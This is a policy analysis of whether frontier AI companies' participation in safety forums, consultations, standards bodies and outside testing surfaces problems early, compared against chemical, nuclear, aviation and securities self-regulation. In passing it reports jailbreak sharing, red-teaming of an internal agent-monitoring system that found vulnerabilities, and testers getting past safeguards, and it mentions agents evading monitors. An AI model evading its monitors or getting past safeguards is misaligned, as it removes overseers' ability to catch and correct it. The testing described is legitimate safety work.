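# Company participation in AI safety forums, consultations and standards bodies, and whether it finds problems early

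## How companies take part in AI safety work, and why this might reveal problems early

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also work on its safety and help write the rules for it. A few of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their employees meet in industry forums, answer governments' requests for comment on planned rules, and sit on committees that write technical standards. The companies also let outsiders test their models. Governments have asked for much of this. In 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from leading developers, public promises that carry no legal penalty if broken. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) quotes a commitment to work toward sharing information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities"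 with governments and with each other.

The usual justification for including companies in shared institutions is that developers encounter new dangers before anyone else does, so their participation brings those dangers to light sooner. Critics reply that a company that chooses what to disclose also influences what everyone else looks for and how strict the rules become. Both views could be true of different institutions, or of the same institution at different times.

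### Forums, consultations, committees and tests

An industry forum is a standing body, funded wholly or partly by companies, where they discuss safety and may share information. The main one for frontier models is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023. According to its *Our mission* page, member companies fund it through fees, their representatives make up its operating board, and it does not lobby. An earlier version of the page also mentioned a global advisory board of leaders from across the field, but the current version does not. In May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the criteria on its *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and has a track record of safety. Academics and regulators are therefore not members, although the Forum lists both among the people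 it wants to exchange information with. Information that members share under the agreement they signed in 2025 is confidential. The Forum publishes issue briefs, technical reports and progress updates, and occasionally gives public testimony, as it did before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026.

A consultation is a public body's invitation to comment on a planned rule, framework or code before it is final. In principle anyone can respond, but von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, that a useful reply takes technical knowledge and staff time, and that citizens and public interest groups struggle to match the detail of industry submissions. Little about the process needs to be confidential, and the European Commission keeps a public register of the organisations that take part. The weakness is that outsiders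 cannot tell whose comments changed the final text. Peru's telecoms and energy regulators address this by publishing a "matrix of comments" that gives their reasons for accepting or dismissing submissions. The Canada Energy Regulator addresses the imbalance between industry and the public by paying individuals and non-profit groups from outside the industry to prepare evidence for its hearings.

Members of standards bodies agree on technical documents on how something should be built, tested or managed. In the international and European bodies, national standards organisations send the delegates, many of whom work for companies whose products the standard will cover. Working drafts usually circulate only inside the committee until a comment stage. Anyone can get the finished document, often for a fee, but it doesn't record who proposed or removed a clause. This matters most in the European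 Union, where a product that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request) is presumed to meet the law.

Third-party testers, who work outside the company that built a model, get the closest access to the models. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, assessed AI agents (systems that take actions over many steps with tools, such as running code) in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their intermediate reasoning. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies had a say over the non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own account. The assessment window closed on March 16, and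 the public report appeared about nine weeks later, on May 19. METR stated that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies supply it with model access and usage credits.

Government testers also withhold information, in their case to prevent misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has summarised a Canadian counterpart's argument for "selective disclosure", in which testers publish an evaluation's purpose and method but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards.

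### The case for early detection

The companies' own documents claim, usually in a sentence or two, that this participation reveals problems early. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes the Forum's purpose as strengthening the industry's collective capacity "to anticipate and mitigate large-scale risks". Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 under which developers should have internal controls that get problems "promptly identified and resolved", in the words of National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the accord could uncover flaws in companies' processes before any harm occurs.

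Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, give the fullest version of this argument in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They propose that developers report dangerous capabilities, safety incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) to governments, other developers and independent experts. The argument has four steps: a developer sees something that others cannot, the developer tells them, they recognise the problem or test for it in their own systems, and somebody repairs the model or writes a rule. If any step fails, seeing the problem early doesn't help anyone outside the company.

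The first step has a solid basis. Developers now use their strongest models internally to write code and do AI research, sometimes before the public has access to them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that these uses face limited external oversight, and that policymakers cannot assess risks they cannot see. But developers have to look for risks to see them, and Kolt and colleagues concede that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

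Most of the obvious incentives discourage developers from telling others about problems. Kolt and colleagues list what a developer risks: its commercial secrets, its reputation, legal liability, and exposing itself while competitors stay quiet. They offer a remedy for each. Only developers that contribute information would receive any, which gives outsiders a reason to join and stops free-riding. Reports shared between companies could omit the name of the company concerned. Members could pay a deposit on joining and earn it back by taking part in good faith. Governments could grant a safe harbour, which protects developers from legal liability that arises from reporting.

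Competition law further complicates the exchange. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that direct sharing between AI companies risks breaching antitrust rules against collusion, so a government or private intermediary is needed. The Forum fills this role for its members. Companies disagree about how much legal cover they need. In September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already working together on safety, Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver from antitrust law, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought it unnecessary, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Lawyers had warned that coordination between the big laboratories could count as restricting output. Agreeing to slow development looks far more like restricting output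 than sharing information about a security flaw does, so the legal risk probably depends on what the companies discuss.

The information must also reach someone who can act on it. Kolt and colleagues say a government body needs the security to protect the information, the competence to understand it, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. Few regulators have all four. Von Knebel describes agencies with small budgets that cannot match private-sector pay. Even a well-staffed agency would face the unsolved problem that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, and *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to translate a test score into a level of risk. A rival developer is in some ways a better recipient because it has similar models and can quickly check them for the same flaw, but it cannot make rules and has no duty to the public.

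Evidence that participation reveals problems early is uneven. The Forum reports that its members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), and that this supported their efforts to make models safer. It doesn't describe specific flaws or say who found them or when. Withholding those details is reasonable while vulnerabilities are live, but it means outsiders can't check whether the exchange revealed anything sooner. Testing is better documented. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. They also report that British and American government testers found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the companies then strengthened. In these examples, the companies gave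 outsiders access, and the outsiders found problems the companies had missed.

### The case against

Companies have reason to withhold the findings that matter most. Charnock and colleagues observe that a developer may not want to release the results of a stress test that its safeguards failed, and that public disclosure rules could even discourage it from examining its own practices closely. Company promises tend to leave room for this. Under its safety framework, Google DeepMind will "aim to share relevant information" with governments where appropriate if a model reaches a critical capability level, the company's term for a threshold of serious danger, and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this passage half marks because of words such as "may" and "aim to".

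Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can hardly verify a company's report and that a developer could understate its risks. They still think the incentive to mislead is weak, since regulators can later hold a published statement against the company. This deters false statements better than omissions, because the published record does not contain what the company left out.

Some risks can also get attention at the expense of others. The Forum concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats, and it defends this narrow scope by arguing that other channels already address more general AI problems. A hiring tool that ranks applicants unfairly would be outside its remit. Von Knebel describes a related process, information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with complex material or give them a favourable selection of it, until decisions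 rest on industry's data alone. He also argues that too many industry members on an expert panel can tilt its advice toward commercial interests. His example is the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had only four ethicists among its 52 members. Its guidelines were praised around the world, but the group had removed proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision".

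The wider worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence makes rules serve the industry at the public's expense. Following Carpenter and Moss, von Knebel separates strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no rule, from weak capture, where the result merely falls well short of what policy could have achieved. Several critics of the frontier companies now fear that capture will tighten rules, rather than loosen them as people usually expect. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, argued in September 2026 that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead by letting them set the standards for everyone else, as InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary on the White House accord, argues that if the accord's terms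 become law, its six signatories will have "pre-written the rules". Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, so he also has a commercial interest in the debate, but that does not make him wrong. The fears of looser and stricter rules are compatible, because a company can press for light duties where they would affect it and heavy ones where they would affect only its rivals.

When a forum keeps a warning confidential, its members get it early, but hospitals, software maintainers and the police may get it late or never. The same goes for a tester's private report. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside testers only partly solve this problem if the company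 sets their task. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside assessment, "where appropriate", mainly as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations and claims, though the Forum also values independent methods and extra expertise. Testers who check a company's claims may miss problems that the claims don't cover.

### Faults in systems and faults in rules

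Early detection can mean finding a fault in an AI system, such as a jailbreak that works or an agent that evades its monitor. It can also mean finding a fault in a planned rule or test, such as a definition that misses the dangerous cases, a deadline nobody can meet, or an evaluation that measures the wrong ability. Kolt and colleagues mention a large fault of this second kind: early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build many different products.

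Consultations seem much better suited to revealing faults in rules than faults in models. The draft rule is public, so spotting its weaknesses takes expertise but no privileged access, and companies that will have to follow it have a strong reason to read it closely. Vulnerabilities in models can be found at any time, but the regulator sets the consultation's dates, and a published submission describing a vulnerability would expose it to attackers. For these reasons, forums and third-party tests are better suited to faults in systems.

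A company gains by pointing out that a draft is unworkable or too strict, but gains little by pointing out that it is too lax or contains a loophole the company could use. Academics, public interest groups and smaller competitors have to find those faults, so von Knebel's observation about resources matters for detecting problems as well as for fairness.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Information sharing is the voluntary, ongoing exchange of knowledge about threats, flaws or dangerous capabilities; it runs in several directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting means telling an authority that something has gone wrong, usually because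 a rule requires it by a deadline. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, which the affected company's own staff normally lead. The Forum works on information sharing, and the slides rule out any role for it in mandatory reporting.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, already requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity.

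Who hears about near misses depends on whether companies share them voluntarily or must report them by law. The Forum holds that many should be shared voluntarily, because broad legal triggers would swamp regulators with trivial reports and discourage companies from speaking freely. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a forum can trigger a duty to report. The worry about candour is plausible, but near misses are the earliest warnings, and under the Forum's approach a government would learn of one only if a company chose to mention it. *The Closing Window* instead calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, and legal protection for employees who speak out. The disagreement is not simply between companies and their critics, since Kolt and colleagues, who include Google DeepMind staff, list near misses among the things governments should be told about.

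### Four questions for every case

Comparing institutions as different as a nuclear operators' association and a European drafting committee requires questions that apply to all of them. The first is what problem came to light, and whether it was in a system or in a rule. The second is who noticed it first. If participation does reveal problems early, this should often be a participating company or a tester whom a company let in. If a victim or a journalist noticed first, participation deserves little credit. The third is how long it took before others knew. This includes the detection delay, between an event and its discovery, and the further time before the discoverer told anyone else. The two should be counted separately, because a company with good monitoring and cautious lawyers might detect problems quickly but disclose them slowly, and better monitoring would not speed up its disclosure.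 The fourth is what changed afterwards, which could be a repaired model, a redrafted clause, a new duty, or nothing.

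## Four older industry safety bodies: chemicals, nuclear power, aviation and securities

Safety bodies in chemicals, nuclear power, aviation and securities trading have operated for decades, long enough to judge their records. All of them rely on companies' cooperation, but they differ in who inspects a company, who is told the result and what happens if it is bad.

### Chemicals: Responsible Care

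In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in Canada the following year, and the main US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones, and no company could solve the problem alone.

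Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes specified activities but left results to the company. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it restricts how far competitors may punish each other for breaking a collective agreement.

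King and Lenox tested two opposing predictions. One was that peer pressure, shared norms and technical advice would make members cleaner even without penalties. The other was that companies would join for the good reputation and then make less effort, because outsiders could no longer tell them apart from careful companies.

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the emissions that US factories have had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the smallest spill that must legally be reported, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic therefore counted 5,000 times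 as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each line of business and each year, they estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit. A factory's score was the gap between its actual and predicted emissions, and a company's score was the average across its factories, weighted by size. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved each year.

Companies were more likely to join Responsible Care if they were larger, better known, or polluted heavily for their size and sector. After 1990, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that compares each company only with itself over time. That method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence in either direction. King and Lenox were therefore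 cautious about saying that Responsible Care made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Members kept to roughly their earlier pace after 1990 while non-members sped up, possibly because the programme drew public attention to them.

The study acknowledges several limits. Its models explained little of the variation between companies. Members may also have reported emissions more thoroughly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Emissions were only part of what the codes covered, and the study did not measure accidents, which had prompted the programme.

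*Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified collective action problems in the design, since each company benefits from the industry's good name whether or not it contributes. The industry replied that it had since replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). This answers the criticism of the design but does not dispute the finding about the 1990s. King later claimed some credit for the improvement, citing a federal government report, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*.

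*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the national commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives a more favourable account of the programme. It cites research that credits the programme's success to executives of leading firms, who put pressure on lagging firms at industry meetings. The executives may well have done so, but King and Lenox could not find an effect of that pressure in the emissions data.

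In its first decade, Responsible Care did little to help outsiders detect problems. Companies reported on themselves to their own association. About ten years after the programme began, two academics, King and Lenox, found that members were lagging. They could do so only because the law required every large factory to publish its emissions, and they note that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

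### Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry reorganised itself after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The presidential commission on the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict government rules. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

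*Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of INPO, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, argues that rival companies cooperated because the unsafe utilities among them threatened the whole industry. Before the accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, every operator knew that another company's meltdown could end its own business.

INPO's main tool is the inspection. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, which describes the system as it stood around 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team spent two weeks analysing data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing and reviewing the report.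 Inspectors read records and watched crews in simulators, and INPO discouraged them from working through a checklist. INPO matched industry salaries, so it avoided the shortage of expertise that government inspectorates often have.

INPO gave the results only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers. It posted useful lessons, without the plant's name, on a private website for the whole industry. It also met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, four times a year to discuss trends and notified it of serious problems at particular plants, but gave none of this information directly to the public.

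INPO's grades were confidential, but other utilities heard them. Once a year, its president read out a grade from one (the best) to five for every site at a private meeting of the chief executives of all 26 utilities. About 40% of sites received a one, and 10 to 15% received a three or a four. An executive whose plant got a four had to explain it on the spot. A five meant shutting the plant down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Other utilities often offered to lend staff to poor performers.

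Insurance added a financial incentive. Nuclear utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers their own losses, such as property damage and interruptions to power. Its staff could read the INPO grades but not copy them, and it charged lower premiums for sites with better grades. No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to prove that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have faced a discussion about cancelling its cover.

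INPO established its authority at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO thought the response of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, was inadequate, so it scheduled more inspections and sent more letters. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO found the problems, told the company first and then helped force a change, but this took more than three years, and the plant ran for much of that time. Forcing the change also required a regulator with the power to close the plant.

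Wider evidence is favourable but less precise. The commission reports fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold reduction in what it calls collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s, and it credits INPO with part of the improvement. The NRC was tightening its own rules over the same years, so nobody can say how much INPO contributed. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an industry-funded organisation can judge the industry impartially. The grades and reports that might settle the question are confidential.

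### Aviation: protected reports and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

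NASA, which does aeronautics research but does not regulate airlines, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send it accounts of mistakes and hazards. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details. They remove identifying details, add the account to a searchable public database, and alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. Because NASA does not pass on reporters' identities, a pilot can admit a mistake without giving the FAA evidence for a penalty. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, and it waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

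The FAA added its own non-punitive reporting programmes in the late 1990s. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes an airline crew who reported that in 2017 they had landed on a taxiway instead of the runway at an airport without a control tower. They said they had seen only the taxiway lights. Investigators found that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the airport could remove the hazard before another crew made the same mistake. The FAA still takes legal action over reckless or deliberate violations.

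Individual reports help with individual hazards, but to find patterns across airlines, the industry and government formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997. According to a CAST presentation, the team's members include airline associations, Boeing, Airbus, pilots' and controllers' unions, the FAA and NASA. They decide by consensus, and companies adopt the resulting fixes voluntarily. A companion programme pools data from operators that account for 99% of US commercial airline operations, including information they supply voluntarily.

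The response to false ground-proximity alarms shows how a near miss, or a precursor to one, leads to a fix. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. Analysts learned from voluntary reports that it sometimes sounded when the aircraft was not in danger, so pilots were becoming desensitised to it. They worked out which conditions set off the false alarms, and CAST agreed on two changes to reduce them. Reports of false alarms then fell. Airlines don't have to adopt CAST's changes, but FAA inspectors check that they have considered the risks CAST identifies, and can increase surveillance of an airline that has not.

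CAST is best known for an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a US commercial flight between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits this to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, attributes the fall to CAST's measures without that qualification. The FAA's version is easier to defend, though it gives no estimate of CAST's share.

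The starting point also makes the result look more impressive than it is. Matthews (2007), in *A Stellar CAST*, traces the target to a White House commission set up in August 1996 in response to what he calls a crisis. Six months later the commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. After an unusually bad period, accident figures tend to improve even if nobody does anything. Fatal airline crashes are also so rare that one disaster can change the figures for a decade. The original target was for the fatal accident rate, whereas the headline result is for fatality risk, which also depends on how many people die in each crash.

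On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. There had been warnings for years. Flying magazine reported more than 15,000 close encounters between airliners and helicopters at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, 85 of them extremely close. After an earlier incident in which an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter, a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route involved, but the FAA did not do so, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

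The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, concluded that the FAA's air traffic organisation had had several opportunities to identify the risk, FedScoop reported. The organisation's failures were in analysing the data and assessing the risk. Fear of reporting had also returned, although the system is well known for protecting people who file reports. The board heard that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner.

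After the crash the FAA closed part of the route and restricted traffic near the airport. The NTSB issued 50 safety recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, on subjects including route design, data sharing and collision avoidance (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*). Some were still open in July 2026, when the board's chairwoman complained publicly about the delay (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). The controllers and pilots who first noticed the danger worked inside the system and their reports reached it, but the FAA failed to act on them.

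### Securities: FINRA and its predecessor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers and for themselves. It is a private self-regulatory organisation, funded by the industry, that sets and enforces rules for its members. Broker-dealers have to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's securities regulator, approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its decisions, which can then go to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Thomas is one of several people proposing a similar body for AI developers.

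FINRA began in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. At the end of 2008 it supervised nearly 4,900 firms. It routinely examined each firm every one, two or four years, depending on risk, and also carried out about 5,000 examinations a year in response to complaints, tips and referrals. Between 2004 and 2008 FINRA and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 firms and banned an average of 433 individuals a year. On paper this is the strongest of the four systems, with compulsory membership, regular inspection, penalties and a government supervisor.

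It still missed two of the largest frauds in American history. Both were Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money. Allen Stanford's companies sold about $7.2 billion of supposedly safe certificates of deposit (fixed-term bank deposits that pay interest) from a bank in Antigua. Bernard Madoff's investment business collapsed in December 2008, leaving estimated losses of $64 billion. FINRA's board asked four of its public governors to find out why, and their findings are in *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009). The committee's lawyers reviewed examination files and conducted 60 interviews, but only with people still working at FINRA, and they got no information directly from the SEC or the firms involved. The review is therefore FINRA's inquiry into itself, although a harsh one.

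In the Stanford case the warnings came early. Between 2003 and 2005 NASD heard from at least five credible sources that the certificates might be fraudulent:

- In June 2003 a former employee told an arbitration panel that the firm had pressed him to move clients' money to the Antiguan bank. The examiners who inspected the firm that year knew of his claim, but the file contains no sign that anyone contacted him.
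- In September 2003 an anonymous writer who claimed to be an insider described a "massive Ponzi scheme". An analyst in Washington decided that certificates of deposit were not securities, so NASD had no authority, and passed the letter to the SEC. The Dallas office, which was responsible for the firm, first saw it in May 2009.
- In December 2004 the Dallas office learned that the SEC was investigating the firm and had received help from another former employee, who said Stanford's firm had dismissed her for refusing to sell the certificates without proper checks.
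- In July 2005 the SEC's Fort Worth office sent a five-page letter explaining why the bank's investments could not have produced the returns it was paying.

By 2005 the lead examiner in Dallas had independently become suspicious. Commissions on the certificates provided much of the firm's revenue. The bank paid the firm 3% of each deposit every year, but he had never seen a commission of more than about $50 for such a referral. An enforcement lawyer in the same office maintained that the certificates lay outside NASD's jurisdiction, and the office cut the investigation short, ending it with a $10,000 fine for misleading advertising. FINRA did not begin investigating whether the programme was a fraud until January 2008, more than four years after the anonymous letter. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004 and nearly five times as much by February 2009, when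 the SEC stopped the sales. A jury convicted Stanford in 2012.

The main problem in this case was the handling of warnings rather than detection. Several people had recognised the fraud and told the self-regulator, but it scattered their warnings across different offices and databases. Bowsher and colleagues found that no one on its staff ever knew about all of them. Senior managers in Washington did not see the SEC's letter until December 2008. The SEC shares the blame because it suspected fraud by 2005 but did not act until 2009.

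In the Madoff case, by contrast, the committee found no evidence that FINRA or NASD received any tip about his fraud before he confessed. Madoff ran the fraudulent investment business on a separate floor, kept separate bank accounts and told examiners that he had no customer accounts. FINRA had authority over his brokerage but not over investment advice. Its staff examined the brokerage at least every other year for two decades, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. The records they saw still contained clues, including large recurring payments to a related firm that brought in investors, but the examiners did not follow them up. The routine examinations depended almost entirely on what firms chose to say about themselves.

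The government did no better. A review published by the SEC (2009) found that the agency's examiners had not obtained trading data from an independent source. If they had, they would probably have discovered that the trades were fictitious.

Bowsher and colleagues recommended that FINRA check members' data against outside sources, give examiners direct access to every complaint about a firm, and seek authority over investment advisers. FINRA created an office dedicated to detecting fraud, a step the committee had endorsed.

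### Which features went with early detection

Inspection helped most where the inspectors gathered their own evidence. INPO's teams spent two weeks inside a plant and found employees asleep. Examiners from FINRA and the SEC visited Madoff but relied on documents he controlled. Responsible Care had no outside inspection in the 1990s, so nobody could test the companies' self-assessments.

Protecting people who report problems seems best suited to honest mistakes and faulty equipment, because the person reporting usually wants the problem fixed. The taxiway landing and the false alarms are both examples. Fraud is harder to uncover this way, since the people responsible have good reason to keep quiet. The warnings about Stanford came from an anonymous writer and from employees who had already lost their jobs. Near misses in AI could fall into either group, depending on whether a company made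 a mistake or hid one.

INPO, CAST and FINRA each had an outside regulator behind them, so having one cannot explain why they performed so differently. The regulator's willingness to act mattered more. The NRC shut down Peach Bottom, while the SEC let Stanford keep selling for years after SEC staff had described the scheme in writing. At Reagan National, the FAA both regulated safety and ran air traffic control, so it would have had to find fault with itself.

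Penalties can push companies to keep their promises, but they can also give companies a reason to hide problems. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Their evidence supports this for effort, since companies that face no consequences may not do what they promised, but not for finding hidden problems. FINRA could expel a firm and end its business, which gave Madoff a strong reason to deceive its examiners. The FAA gets information by waiving some penalties and keeps the rest for people who act recklessly or refuse to cooperate.

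Shared liability gave nuclear utilities a reason to look for problems at one another's plants, and it may be the hardest feature to copy. Chemical companies and nuclear utilities each shared a reputation within their industry, but King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing public opinion, without reducing pollution. Nuclear utilities also shared insurance costs, which they could not avoid by changing public opinion.

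Four cases are too few to show which of the five features, if any, led to problems being found earlier, because the features tend to occur together. INPO had independent inspectors, insurance, peer pressure and a powerful regulator, all in a small industry with few plant designs and little competition. The Deepwater Horizon commission hesitated to copy it wholesale for oil drilling, which has more companies, more varied technologies and more valuable trade secrets. The four bodies also pursued different goals, and there is no common measure for toxic emissions, reactor shutdowns, deaths in crashes and undetected frauds.

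The choice of cases also biases the picture. Much of the detail about FINRA and Reagan National comes from inquiries that followed disasters. When an inspector finds a problem and the company quietly repairs it, almost no public record remains, especially at INPO, so these accounts probably understate how often such bodies succeed. Confidentiality could equally hide failures that happened to cause no accident. Several of the bodies also began after a disaster, when governments were tightening rules and fear was already making companies more careful. Only King and Lenox compared companies inside a scheme with companies outside it, and the dirtier companies had been more likely to join.

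## The Frontier Model Forum and its agreement to share information

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, seven years before the Frontier Model Forum existed, to discuss the effects of their technology. Universities, charities and campaign groups later joined. The founders gave the partnership's board equal numbers of directors from companies and from outside them.

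Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. Its resignation letter said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted outright bans on facial recognition and other biometric tools that allow mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to endorse because some of its members sold such tools. Other non-profits stayed, so this was one member's view. Non-profits had seats in the Partnership, but Access Now's complaint was that they had too little influence over the companies.

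The Partnership also helped start the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in late 2020 and was modeled on aviation's shared accident records. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors group reports about the same event into a single incident. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a separate non-profit, later took over the database from the Partnership. Because most entries come from the press, a victim, customer or journalist has usually noticed the harm before it is recorded. The database can show that the same kind of failure keeps happening at different companies, but it seldom includes near misses or anything from inside a laboratory. Its advantage over the Forum's private channel is that it can record a failure without a company's permission.

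### How the Forum is organised

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Under its membership criteria as of September 2024, a company had to build such models, acknowledge publicly that they pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for managing those risks, and show that its safety reviews could delay or stop a release. It also had to support outside evaluations and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

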